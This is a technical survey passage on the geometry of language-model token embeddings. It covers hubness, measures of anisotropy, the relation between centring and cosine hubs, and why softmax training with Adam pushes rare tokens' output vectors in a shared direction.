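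Radovanović and colleagues had already identified settings without hubs. They drew on a theorem by Newman and Rinott (1985) for points whose coordinates are independent and follow the same distribution. Let X, Y and Z be three values from that distribution, and let β be the correlation between (X − Y)² and (X − Z)². If β is positive, a value close to one random value tends to be close to others as well, so points in some positions are more likely to be near neighbours of other points. If β is zero, the in-degrees at k = 1 approach a Poisson distribution with mean 1, in which large values are extremely rare. If β is positive, and first the dimension and then the number of points grows without limit, the in-degree of a typical point tends to 0 while the variance of the in-degrees tends to infinity, so nearly all points become antihubs and a tiny minority become enormous hubs.

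For Gaussian coordinates β is 1/4, and for coordinates spread uniformly over an interval it is 1/7. This fits the experiments of Radovanović and colleagues, who measured a k-skewness of 19.21 for Gaussian data and 5.45 for uniform data in 100 dimensions.

Whether hubs persist depends on whether the number of points or the dimension goes to infinity first. If the number of points does, the hubs vanish in all the settings that Newman and Rinott studied, because each point's neighbours become so close that the density hardly changes between them. But the number of points required rises steeply with dimension, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is far too small in a space of a thousand dimensions unless the vectors have a very low intrinsic dimension.

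The 2016 paper by Hara, Radovanović and colleagues largely settled the disagreement by concluding that hubs require both a density gradient and high dimensionality. One-dimensional Gaussian data have a density gradient but no hubs, because no point on a line can be the nearest neighbour of more than two others. Data spread evenly over a sphere lack hubs in any number of dimensions, because there is no density gradient to direct the nearest-neighbour edges. Salvy and colleagues confirmed the sphere result with 20,000 points in 32 dimensions, finding hubs in Gaussian data but none in data spread evenly over a sphere.

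Some recent work still attributes hubness to dimension alone. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes it as a general consequence of high-dimensional geometry that is not tied to any specific distribution, but the sphere is a counterexample. The error is harmless for most practical purposes. Tomašev and Mladenić (2013), in *Class imbalance and the curse of minority hubs*, acknowledge that data without boundaries need not have hubs, but add that such data seldom arise in applications. A trained embedding matrix is very unlikely to be an exception, because its rows form clusters and differ in length.

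### Hubs with a local centre

If the Gaussian account is right, removing the advantage of central points should remove the hubs. To remove it, Hara and colleagues took the squared distance between two points and subtracted each point's squared distance to the mean. This leaves only the term −2(x − c) · (q − c) from the equation above, which averages zero over q for every x. On 1,000 Gaussian points in 1,000 dimensions, k-skewness at k = 10 fell from 2.83 to 0.38.

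The same correction had mixed results on real data. In gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, it lowered k-skewness from 7.52 to 1.51. In recordings of spoken letters, which fall into 26 classes, it raised k-skewness from 1.96 to 7.16, and the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier fell from 92% to 79%. Hara and colleagues then replaced the overall mean with the average of each point's nearest neighbours. This reduced k-skewness to 0.50 for the leukaemia data and 0.88 for the spoken letters, and the classifier's accuracy on the letters rose to 93%.

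The number of points also affects whether hubs lie near the overall mean or near local means. In *Localized Centering*, Hara, Suzuki and colleagues (2015) generated artificial word-count vectors, scaled them to length 1 and compared them by dot product. With 2,000 vectors in 4,000 dimensions, the hubs were the vectors most similar to the overall mean, and subtracting that mean cut k-skewness from 4.45 to 0.27. With 10,000 vectors in 500 dimensions, subtracting the mean barely changed k-skewness (5.88 to 5.82). There, in-degree correlated at only 0.18 with similarity to the overall mean, but at 0.77 with similarity to the average of a vector's 20 nearest neighbours. Token embedding matrices also have many more rows than dimensions, so their hubs may well lie near local means too, and a token far from the overall mean can still be a hub.

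The odd tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins found, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", were unusually close to the average of all token vectors. Under Euclidean distance, geometry alone would make tokens near the average likely hubs, but why these particular tokens ended up there depends on how the model was trained.

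## How does anisotropy differ from hubness?

Under Euclidean distance, a point's chance of becoming a hub depends on how far it lies from the mean of the data, or of its cluster, not on where it lies relative to the origin. Cosine similarity instead compares directions from the origin. Anisotropy usually refers to those directions, so a table of embeddings can be highly anisotropic without having Euclidean hubs, and vice versa.

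### Measures of anisotropy

The most common measure is the average cosine between random pairs of vectors, and it has a simple geometric meaning. Scale every vector to length 1 and let m be the mean of the results. Then

average cosine = ‖m‖²,

provided that the average includes each vector's cosine with itself. The average is (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ x̂ᵢ · x̂ⱼ, where x̂ᵢ is vector i at length 1, and moving the sums inside the dot product gives m · m. Without the self-pairs it becomes (n‖m‖² − 1) / (n − 1), a negligible difference for a whole vocabulary. So the average cosine gives the length of one vector and no other information about the cloud of points.

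The identity also gives the exact average cosine in one pass over the table, so sampling is unnecessary. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, suspect that published averages disagree because some researchers sampled only 1,000 pairs. But cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the average over 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most about 0.03, which is too small to explain large disagreements.

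The mean-norm ratio, which is the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the vectors, is closely related to the average cosine. If all vectors are equally long, the square of the ratio equals the average cosine. When lengths differ, long vectors count for more in the ratio than in the average cosine. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, computed both measures for the hidden states of three code models. In CodeLlama, the lowest ratio of any layer was 0.85, whose square is 0.72, and the lowest average cosine was 0.74.

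Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, introduced a score based on the sum in the denominator of the softmax. For a direction c of length 1, let

Z(c) = Σᵢ exp(c · wᵢ),

where the sum runs over all rows wᵢ of a table W. The score I(W) is the smallest value of Z(c) divided by the largest, so it equals 1 if every direction gives the same sum. Nobody can try every direction, so researchers usually try only the eigenvectors of WᵀW, the main axes of the table as measured from the origin. This shortcut is unreliable. When Rudman and colleagues rotated a set of points, which changes no angle or distance, its score moved from 0.445 to 0.673.

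Other measures look at how variance is distributed. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the variances along the principal axes of the cloud, measured around its mean. The seven-step definition of IsoScore by Rudman and colleagues simplifies to

k = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² and IsoScore = (k − 1) / (d − 1).

Here k is the effective number of dimensions (unrelated to the k of neighbour lists). Equal variances give k = d and a score of 1, while points on a straight line give k = 1 and a score of 0. Because the variances are measured around the mean, shifting the whole cloud does not change the score. Rudman and colleagues consider this a requirement, since isotropy in the strict sense depends only on the covariance. The two kinds of measure capture different properties, and some papers, such as *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026), compute both average cosine and IsoScore.

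Four points are enough to show how anisotropy and hubness differ. The cross in this table consists of the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The averages include each point paired with itself, and I(W) is computed over all directions.

| Points | Average cosine | Mean-norm ratio | I(W) | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Cross, ten times larger | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 1 |
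| Cross, shifted by (10, 0) | 0.995 | 0.998 | below 0.001 | 1 |
| Cross, stretched tenfold sideways | 0 | 0 | below 0.001 | 0.02 |

I(W) falls when the cross is stretched or shifted, whereas the average cosine doesn't detect the stretching and IsoScore doesn't detect the shift. But I(W) also falls when the cross is only enlarged, so a low value is hard to interpret. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, describe I(W) as independent of magnitude, but the enlarged cross is a counterexample. They computed I(W) for the unembedding matrices of 108 small models, and most scores were close to 0.5, so it hardly distinguished the models.

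### Three shapes with a high average cosine

A high average cosine can come from a shift of the whole cloud, from a few dominant coordinates, or from a narrow cone.

In a shifted cloud, every vector is the sum of one large shared vector and a smaller individual part. Such a cloud can easily look like a cone from the origin. For example, if a ball of radius 1 is centred 10 units from the origin, every point in it lies within 6° of the line from the origin to the centre. But the sideways spread of a true cone grows in proportion to vector length, unlike that of a shifted ball.

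In 2019, Gao and colleagues described token embeddings as forming a narrow cone, but later work suggests that the embeddings are shifted in a shared direction instead. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) cites evidence that the embeddings of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa drift in one direction and resemble a cone only after projection to fewer dimensions. According to *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024), Biś and colleagues showed in 2021 that subtracting the average embedding makes the embeddings almost perfectly isotropic.

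Rudman and colleagues agree that a narrow cone is not needed to explain the data, but they dispute the near-perfect isotropy that Biś and colleagues measured with I(W), arguing that I(W) is close to 1 for any data with a mean of zero. That claim is too strong, because the stretched cross has a mean of zero and scores below 0.001, and in one of Rudman and colleagues' own tests I(W) fell as they stretched a centred Gaussian. The objection does hold for short vectors, because the exponential in I(W) then varies little in any direction. BERT's token vectors are short. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) measured average lengths of 1.3 to 1.5 in four versions of the model. A high I(W) after centring is therefore weak evidence that BERT's remaining variance is spread evenly across directions.

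Mu and Viswanath studied five sets of older word vectors with 300 dimensions, including word2vec and GloVe. The length of the mean vector was between about a quarter and a half of the average length of the word vectors. After they subtracted the mean, about ten directions still had far more variance than the rest, and a word's position along the top two was clearly related to its frequency.

Dominant coordinates are mostly a problem in hidden states. The cosine of two vectors u and v is a sum of one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), so averaging each term over many pairs shows how much each coordinate contributes. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) did this in *All Bark and No Bite* with 500,000 random pairs of hidden states from each of four models. Between one and five of the 768 coordinates often dominated the average cosine. In the tenth and eleventh layers of XLNet, a single coordinate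 contributed at least 99% of it. In the last layer, the top coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

A coordinate with a large constant value shifts every vector along one axis, and subtracting the mean removes that shift. But a dominant coordinate may also vary greatly from token to token, in which case it still dominates the cosines after centring unless one also divides it by its spread. Timkey and van Schijndel tested how much the top coordinate affects the cosines by deleting it and correlating the new cosines with the old. The new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones in the last layer of XLNet, but 99.9% in the embedding matrices of XLNet, GPT-2 and BERT.

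Sets of vectors with the same average cosine similarity can be distributed very differently. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured an average of 0.99 for hidden states in both Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B. Two principal directions contained 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B, but reaching 98% in OPT-6.7B took 3,477 directions.

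### Embedding matrices and hidden states in current models

*Kronecker Embeddings* gives the following figures for the embedding matrices of six models, before any centring:

| Model | Average cosine | Length of mean vector |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

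*Kronecker Embeddings* reports that GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model. This comparison leaves out SmolLM2 and uses the length of the mean vector, which depends on the scale of the table. By average cosine, GPT-OSS-120B ranks fourth of the six models. Its average cosine of 0.05 means that m has a length of √0.05, or 0.22. If the rows are about equally long, their length must be around 100, compared with about 1 in Llama-3.2-1B. GPT-OSS-120B therefore has unusually long embeddings, but they do not share a direction unusually strongly.

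SmolLM2 is the real outlier. *Kronecker Embeddings* attributes this to the model's small size and limited training, but limited training is a doubtful explanation because SmolLM2 and Gemma-3-1B both trained on about two trillion tokens.

The other five averages are low compared with those of older models. Luisto found average cosines from 0.02 to 0.53 in the embedding matrices of 13 such models, with 0.27 for the smallest GPT-2. Closely related models can differ a lot. The average was 0.44 for the version of BERT-base that ignores capital letters and 0.14 for the version that keeps them.

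Hidden states often have much higher average cosines. Holmström and colleagues studied 21 models and measured averages between 0.86 and 0.99 at the layer where each model's representations of different languages overlapped most. Diera and colleagues found averages of 0.74 to 0.98 across all layers of their three code models. They first averaged the hidden states over each program, which probably raised the cosines, because averaging shrinks the parts that differ between vectors and keeps the part they share.

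However, Kulkarni and colleagues found low average cosines among the last-layer hidden states of 108 very small models, which had at most 75 million parameters outside the embeddings. Models with strongly aligned output vectors did not tend to have similarly aligned hidden states, so an anisotropy figure is incomplete without the table or layer it refers to.

### Hubness without anisotropy, and the reverse

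As the first section showed, adding the same vector to every embedding changes the cosines between them but not the distances. For example, adding (3, 3) to (1, 0) and (0, 1) raises their cosine from 0 to 0.96 but leaves them √2 apart. Every Euclidean neighbour list therefore stays the same, and so do the in-degrees and the k-skewness. A shift like this can make an embedding table as anisotropic as one likes without creating or removing any Euclidean hubs.

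Points spread evenly over a sphere have no hubs in any number of dimensions, as explained in the last section. Moving the sphere far from the origin drives the average cosine similarity between points towards 1 but creates no Euclidean hubs.

The isotropic Gaussian is the opposite case. Its average cosine is close to 0 and its IsoScore is close to 1, yet it has strong Euclidean hubs in high dimensions.

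When anisotropy is measured from the spectrum, it can rise while hubness falls. An embedding table whose variance lies almost entirely in two or three directions is highly anisotropic, with an IsoScore near 0. But it behaves like data in two or three dimensions, where a point can't be the nearest neighbour of many others.

### How a shift creates hubs under cosine similarity

The separation breaks down when neighbour lists use cosine similarity or the dot product. The average dot product of a vector x with all vectors q in the table is

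average of x · q = x · μ,

where μ is the mean vector. For cosines, the same holds with x scaled to length 1 and m in place of μ. A token that points in the shared direction is therefore more similar to the rest of the vocabulary, on average, than a token that points elsewhere.

Suzuki, Hara and colleagues (2013), in *Centering Similarity Measures to Reduce Hubs*, show how a nonzero mean vector μ can produce hubness. If h and l are two candidate neighbours and h · μ is larger than l · μ, the difference in their similarity to a random query q is (h − l) · q, which has a positive average, (h − l) · μ. If this difference has a symmetric distribution, h is more similar than l to more than half of all queries. The argument applies to every pair of candidates, so the vector most similar to the mean tends to be more similar to queries than any other candidate is. To produce hubs, this advantage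 must also be large compared with the variation from query to query, as with Euclidean distance.

Centring, or subtracting the mean from every vector, removes the advantage of vectors similar to the mean, because each centred vector's average dot product with the whole centred set is zero. Suzuki and colleagues tested this on 1,000 artificial vectors of length 1 in 300 dimensions, grouped into ten clusters. Before centring, the hubs were the vectors most similar to the mean, and only 22.7% of a vector's ten nearest neighbours came from its own cluster. After centring, the share rose to 31.6%, and no vector had an in-degree above 33.

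A large shift has a further effect. Suppose that every vector is the sum of a long shared vector of length M and an individual part, and let a and b be what remains of two individual parts after removing anything parallel to the shared vector. Then

1 − cosine ≈ ‖a − b‖² / (2M²).

M is the same for all pairs, so ranking neighbours by cosine gives almost the same order as ranking them by the Euclidean distance between the remainders a and b. For an isotropic Gaussian in 100 dimensions, the remainders form an isotropic Gaussian in 99 dimensions, which has strong Euclidean hubs. Shifting the Gaussian therefore produces these hubs under cosine similarity, although there are almost none when it is centred. This explains why scaling off-centre Gaussian data to length 1 removed the skew in Nielsen and Hansen's test only if they subtracted the mean first.

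A strong shift does not always distort neighbour lists, though. One of the scores that Holmström and colleagues computed depends on how often a token's five nearest neighbours by cosine belong to other languages. Centring the hidden states changed this score by only 0.003 on average, despite average cosines of up to 0.99. Many of the nearest neighbours were probably so much closer than other vectors that they remained the nearest with or without the shift.

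Centring leaves one cause of dot-product hubs in place, which is vector length. A long vector gets a large score from every query that points in roughly the same direction. Ouchi, Suzuki and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-Based Neural Dependency Parsing*, built a grammar parser that compares each pair of words with 204,585 pairs from its training data. With the dot product, one training pair was among the ten nearest for 19,407 of 25,148 queries. With cosine similarity, no training pair was among the ten nearest for more than 82 queries. Ouchi and colleagues attribute the difference to the lengths of the vectors.

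### Three senses of degeneration

Researchers use "degeneration" for three conditions that call for different measures: a shared direction, few effective dimensions, and near-duplicate rare tokens.

A shared direction raises the average cosine between token vectors but preserves the differences between them, so the tokens remain distinct. Adding the same vector v to every output vector uᵢ in the unembedding matrix doesn't affect the predictions either. The score of token i for hidden state h becomes uᵢ · h + v · h, and the second term cancels in the softmax because it is the same for all tokens.

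When a table has few effective dimensions, most of its variance lies in a small number of directions. IsoScore can detect this, as can the effective rank that Kulkarni and colleagues used, which measures how evenly a table's singular values are distributed. In their models, tables with a low effective rank usually had a high average cosine, but some had both a high effective rank and a high average cosine, as one would expect when embeddings are spread evenly around a point far from the origin.

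A low effective dimension does not prove that a model has lost a distinction, because directions with little variance may still encode it. Holmström and colleagues found layers in several models where two directions held 98% of the variance. A simple classifier could not identify which of ten languages a token came from using only those two directions, but it was right 96 to 99% of the time using only the remaining ones.

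Near-duplicate rare tokens are a local fault, so measures of the whole embedding table can miss them. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) divides BERT's 30,522 token embeddings into 29,528 valid and 994 invalid ones. BERT also reserves 994 placeholders. In one group, the mean vector has a length of 1.154, and subtracting it leaves vectors with an average length of only 0.125. In the other, the mean vector has a length of 0.937, and subtracting it leaves vectors with an average length of 1.176.

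The tightly packed group must be the 994 placeholders. If the 29,528 valid tokens were packed that closely, the average cosine of the whole table would exceed 0.9, far above the 0.30 and 0.44 that Luisto measured for the two BERT models with this vocabulary. Two placeholders are typically about 0.18 apart, compared with about 1.7 for two valid tokens. But pairs of placeholders make up only about 0.1% of all pairs in the table, so even a cosine of 0.99 between them hardly changes the average.

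## Why can rare tokens be pushed in a shared direction?

BERT's placeholder tokens do not occur in ordinary text, yet their vectors lie close together and far from the origin. The softmax can produce this pattern because every prediction during training changes the output vectors of all tokens, including absent ones. Each prediction moves the vectors of all the wrong answers in the same direction, so rare tokens, which are almost always wrong answers, tend to move together.

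### The gradient of an output vector

Take one position in the training text, with hidden state h and correct next token y. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to y:

L = −log p_y = −u_y · h + log Σⱼ exp(uⱼ · h).

Now differentiate with respect to the output vector u_N of some token N. The second term contributes exp(u_N · h) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ · h) times h, which is p_N h. The first term contributes −h, but only if N is the correct token. Plain gradient descent, known as SGD, subtracts the gradient times a small learning rate η, so

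- a wrong token moves by −η p_N h;
- the correct token moves by +η (1 − p_y) h.

In the three-token vocabulary from the first section, the probabilities were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first token is correct, the three vectors move by +0.33ηh, −0.24ηh and −0.09ηh.

A token that is never correct gets only the first kind of update. Over many positions, its total movement is −η Σ p_N h, a sum of hidden states weighted by the probability the model assigned to the token at each position. If p_N doesn't vary much, the token moves in the direction opposite the average hidden state, and so does every other absent token. This drift requires a nonzero average hidden state, because the updates would mostly cancel if the hidden states pointed evenly in all directions.

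Nearly the same is true of rare tokens. An untrained model with 50,000 tokens gives each a probability of about 1/50,000. Suppose a token is correct once in ten million positions. Over those positions, the pushes away from the hidden states have a total weight of about 200, while the single pull has a weight of about 1. The pushes outweigh the pull until the token's average predicted probability has fallen roughly 200-fold, to its actual frequency.

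The drift is partly useful because it lowers the scores of rare tokens. A model without a separate bias for each token can lower a token's score across all contexts only through the dot product of the token's embedding with the hidden states. It does this by giving the embeddings of rare tokens a component opposite to the average hidden state.

### Higher cosine, same distance

Suppose two absent tokens have the output vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1), and every hidden state is (1, 0). Both tokens score 0, so they have the same probability and get the same push to the left. After enough steps, both vectors have moved by (−3, 0) and are now (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Their cosine has risen from −1 to (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8, but the distance between them is still 2.

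Each token's score has fallen by 3, which cuts its probability to about a twentieth if the other tokens' scores don't change. The next push is weaker by the same factor, so the drift slows under SGD.

Real hidden states vary, so the two pushes differ in size. With h = (1, 0.5), the two tokens would have started with scores of 0.5 and −0.5, and the first would have been pushed 2.7 times as hard. In general, the difference between two absent tokens a and b changes by −η (p_a − p_b) h. Since p_a exceeds p_b exactly when a has the higher dot product with h, a small step of this kind never moves the two tokens further apart and usually moves them closer together. A difference stays unchanged only if it is at a right angle to all the hidden states.

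### How weight decay makes near-duplicates

Weight decay is a common training rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If two tokens get the same push, then

u_a − u_b becomes (1 − δ)(u_a − u_b),

where δ is the shrinkage per step. The pushes keep renewing the shared part of the vectors, but nothing renews the difference.

*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) tested a decay of δ = 0.0001 in runs of 100,000 steps. At full strength throughout, this decay would shrink the difference to less than a twenty-thousandth of its original size (a factor of about e⁻¹⁰). Many training set-ups multiply the decay by the learning rate, which makes it much slower. With a decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0001, the difference takes about 69,000 steps to halve.

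In the example, suppose that the pushes hold the shared part at −3 while decay shrinks the difference to a twentieth of its size. The vectors are then (−3, 0.05) and (−3, −0.05), with a cosine of 0.9994 and a distance of 0.1, so the tokens are near-duplicates by either measure. BERT's placeholders also have a long shared vector and short individual remainders. That doesn't prove that weight decay is responsible, because the gradient alone also draws absent tokens together.

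Weight decay doesn't remove the shared direction, because shrinking all vectors by the same factor leaves every cosine unchanged. Stollenwerk and colleagues list weight decay among the methods that do not suppress anisotropy.

### The theorems of Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues turned the intuition into three theorems in 2019. They fix all hidden states h₁, …, h_M and all output vectors except that of one absent token, w. The loss then depends on w as

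f(w) = (1/M) Σᵢ log(exp(w · hᵢ) + Cᵢ),

where Cᵢ collects the contributions of the other tokens and is constant.

A direction v is *uniformly negative* if v · hᵢ < 0 for every hidden state. Moving w along v lowers the token's score in every context. The first theorem is that if such a direction exists, the best w is infinitely long. Each term of the loss is always above log Cᵢ but approaches it as w moves out along v, because the exponential goes to zero. No finite w therefore minimizes the loss. The uniformly negative directions form a convex cone, meaning that any mixture of two is also uniformly negative, so Gao and colleagues expect absent tokens to move into the same region.

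According to the second theorem, a uniformly negative direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states does not contain the origin. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the states; in two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. If the hull contains the origin, some weighted average of the states is zero, so its dot product with any direction v is also zero, which is impossible if every v · hᵢ is negative. If the hull does not contain the origin, some plane through the origin has all the states on one side, and the direction perpendicular to the plane, pointing to the other side, is uniformly negative.

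The states (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 0) satisfy the condition, with v = (−1, 0). Adding a fourth state, (−1, 0), violates it, because a quarter of each of the first two states plus half of the fourth gives zero. The best w is then finite. If the Cᵢ are equal and large, it is about (−0.57, 0), which still points away from the average state of (0.75, 0). All absent tokens share this optimum, so with everything else fixed they would converge to the same point even without weight decay.

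The third theorem extends the result to rare tokens by splitting the training text into sentences without the token, with loss f, and sentences with it, with loss g. Let ε be the share of sentences that contain the token. The theorem assumes that f curves upwards by at least α in every direction, that g curves downwards by at most β, and that g stays between −B and B. If ε < α / (α + β), then

(distance between the two optima)² ≤ 4εB / (α − ε(α + β)),

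where one optimum is for f alone and the other is for the full text. Two rare tokens are absent from nearly the same sentences, so their versions of f nearly agree, and both end up near the same place.

How close a rare token lies to the absent-token optimum depends on α. With α = 0.01, β = 1 and B = 10, a token found in one of 100,000 sentences lies within 0.2 of that optimum. For a token found in one of 1,000 sentences, the bound is 2.1, which may not restrict the token at all if the vectors have a length of about 1.

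The third theorem also needs a minimum curvature α and a finite optimum. The curvature of f along a direction v is the average of p_N (1 − p_N)(v · h)², which goes to zero as the token's probability does, so f alone has no minimum curvature α over the whole space. In the case covered by the first theorem, it has no finite optimum either. Adding a penalty on squared length would supply both, so the third theorem describes training with such a penalty, or with vectors confined to a limited region.

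### Does layer normalisation guarantee the condition?

Gao and colleagues argued that the convex-hull condition almost always holds in models that apply layer normalisation (LayerNorm) just before the softmax. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies coordinate j by a learned gain gⱼ and adds a learned bias bⱼ.

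After the subtraction, the coordinates sum to zero, so all vectors lie on one hyperplane through the origin, a flat surface with one dimension less than the space. The gain tilts this hyperplane and the bias shifts it. Every output h satisfies

Σⱼ hⱼ / gⱼ = Σⱼ bⱼ / gⱼ.

*Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (Riechers, 2024) describes the same geometry, in which every output, once the bias is subtracted, is orthogonal to the vector with entries 1/gⱼ. The right-hand side of the equation is the hyperplane's offset. If the offset isn't zero, the hyperplane doesn't contain the origin. The convex hull of the hidden states lies within the hyperplane, so it doesn't contain the origin either. Gao and colleagues argue that ordinary training would almost never make the offset exactly zero, and they report checking this empirically.

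But a nonzero offset may still be too small to matter. In two dimensions, the vector before gain and bias is either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). With gains of 1 and a bias of (0.2, 0), the hidden states are (1.2, −1) and (−0.8, 1). The direction (−1, −1) is uniformly negative because its dot product with each hidden state is −0.2. To lower its score by 3 in both contexts, a token would have to move about 21 units along this direction, although the hidden states are less than 1.6 units long. The existence of a shared direction therefore doesn't establish that training pushes tokens far along it.

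The uniformly negative direction also depends on both the mean subtraction and the bias. Without a bias, the hyperplane passes through the origin. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, note that the Llama models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the subtraction. RMSNorm usually has no bias either, and only rescales each vector and applies the gain. Rescaling by a positive number can't change the sign of a dot product, and v can absorb the gain, so RMSNorm neither creates uniformly negative directions nor removes them.

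Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models. Even in the two Llama models, the hidden states were on average nearly perpendicular to the all-ones vector, the direction that LayerNorm would have removed. So that direction can't contribute much to a shared push in these models. If rare tokens do drift together in them, the average hidden state must point in another direction.

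Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, found that the condition almost always held in practice, even without LayerNorm. They also almost never saw two hidden states with a dot product of zero or less. If every pair has a positive dot product, the negative of any hidden state is a uniformly negative direction. A coordinate that is positive in every hidden state would also give such a direction, and the dominant coordinates described in the last section are plausible candidates.

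### From a cone to a common drift

The proofs of Gao and colleagues hold everything fixed except one output vector. In training, the hidden states move too. The gradient moves h by a multiple of

u_y − Σᵢ pᵢ uᵢ,

towards the correct token and away from the probability-weighted average of all tokens. If many rare tokens have drifted to one side, this average includes a small component on that side, and h moves slightly the other way. The two drifts can therefore reinforce each other, which an analysis with fixed hidden states can't capture.

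Biś and colleagues (2021) proposed an explanation that doesn't require a fixed set of hidden states. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, summarise it as the "common enemy effect". At each step, the current hidden state pushes every output vector except the correct one in the same direction. That direction can change from step to step, and the explanation doesn't require any direction to be negative for all contexts. Tokens that are rarely correct still accumulate nearly the same pushes. On this account, the cloud of embeddings shifts as a whole, as the two vectors in the example did, instead of narrowing into a cone.

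Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk consider this account incomplete because it ignores the factor p_N. The pushes have the same direction but very different sizes, and the gradients of all output vectors add up to

Σᵢ pᵢ h − h = 0,

since the probabilities sum to 1. Under SGD, the mean output vector therefore never moves. The same is true of SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients. Rare tokens can still drift together, but the frequent tokens have to make up for it. If 990 rare tokens each move 0.01 to the left, the remaining 10 move 0.99 to the right on average. The average hidden state would then separate rare tokens from frequent ones, but the cloud as a whole would stay where it was.

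Language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each averaged gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. A token with small but consistent gradients then takes steps almost as large as any other token's. In the three-token example, Adam's first step changes every coordinate of every vector by η. The correct token moves one way and the other two move the opposite way, so each coordinate of the mean shifts by η/3. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that Adam's estimate of the squared gradient is roughly proportional to a token's frequency. Adam therefore multiplies the gradient of a token 10,000 times rarer by a factor about 100 times larger.

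Once the mean has moved, the loss doesn't move it back, because adding the same vector to every token's embedding doesn't change the softmax output, as the last section showed. The softmax explains why the pushes share a direction, but the whole cloud shifts only if the optimiser also enlarges small pushes.

### Measuring the drift

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, measured the drift directly by training existing models further on Korean or mathematical text and recording how the output vectors moved. Tokens that were never the correct next token in the new text moved largely along a single line. In four model and data combinations, one direction accounted for 66 to 81% of their total squared movement, compared with 3 to 13% for tokens that were correct at least 1,000 times. The absent tokens also moved 2.5 to 5 times as far, although SGD would have given them only tiny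 steps.

They then tested whether the negative of the average hidden state, computed before the new training, predicted this direction. The cosine similarity was 0.40 for Qwen2.5-0.5B on Korean and 0.65 for Pythia-1.4B on mathematics, compared with about 0.03 and 0.02 for random directions. Correcting for Adam's rescaling raised the Qwen figure to 0.50. Both results fell short of 0.7, the threshold Han and colleagues had set in advance for a good prediction. The average hidden state thus explains an important part of the drift. The drift probably differs from the prediction because hidden states change during training and Adam rescales each coordinate separately.

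Weight decay doesn't seem to cause the drift. When Han and colleagues switched it off in two models, the new training damaged old abilities about as much as it did with weight decay on, and they trace that damage to the movement of the output vectors. These experiments started from trained models, so they don't show how much of the original shared direction arose in the same way.

### The role of weight tying

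The push acts on output vectors. If a model has separate input and output tables, a row of its embedding matrix gets a gradient only when its token occurs in the input, so an absent token's input vector can't drift against the hidden states. In the five models with separate tables that Han and colleagues examined, 35 to 51% of the numbers in the embedding matrix showed no trace of a gradient after the new training, while every number in the unembedding matrices showed one. If weight decay applies to the embedding matrix, however, an absent token's vector shrinks towards zero, which makes it a likely hub under Euclidean distance.

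When the input and output vectors share a table, the same push moves the input vectors as well. Lopardo and colleagues tracked how far each kind of vector moved in a one-billion-parameter model with separate tables. After 20,000 steps, the output vectors had an average cosine of 0.56 with their starting values, compared with 0.87 for the input vectors.

The average cosines from *Kronecker Embeddings* in the last section fit this account, since they are higher for the tied embedding matrices of Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B than for the untied ones of Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3. But the tied models are also much smaller, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of tying.

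### What a cosine penalty can and cannot prevent

Gao and colleagues proposed adding γ times the average cosine between token vectors to the loss. By the identity in the last section, this amounts to penalising ‖m‖², the squared length of the mean of the vectors after scaling each to length 1. Zhang and colleagues set out to prove that the penalty can't rule out degeneration.

For one absent token, the penalty is the dot product of its direction with a fixed vector c, which points along the average direction of the other tokens. The penalty depends only on the direction of the token's vector, so it can't limit the vector's length. If −c is uniformly negative, an infinitely long vector along −c minimises both the original loss and the penalty.

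Zhang and colleagues think this is likely, because training aligns tokens with the hidden states for which they are correct. That is doubtful for a large vocabulary, because most tokens are rare and the average, c, counts each token once. Once the rare tokens have drifted in the direction opposite to the hidden states, c points that way too, and the penalty opposes further drift.

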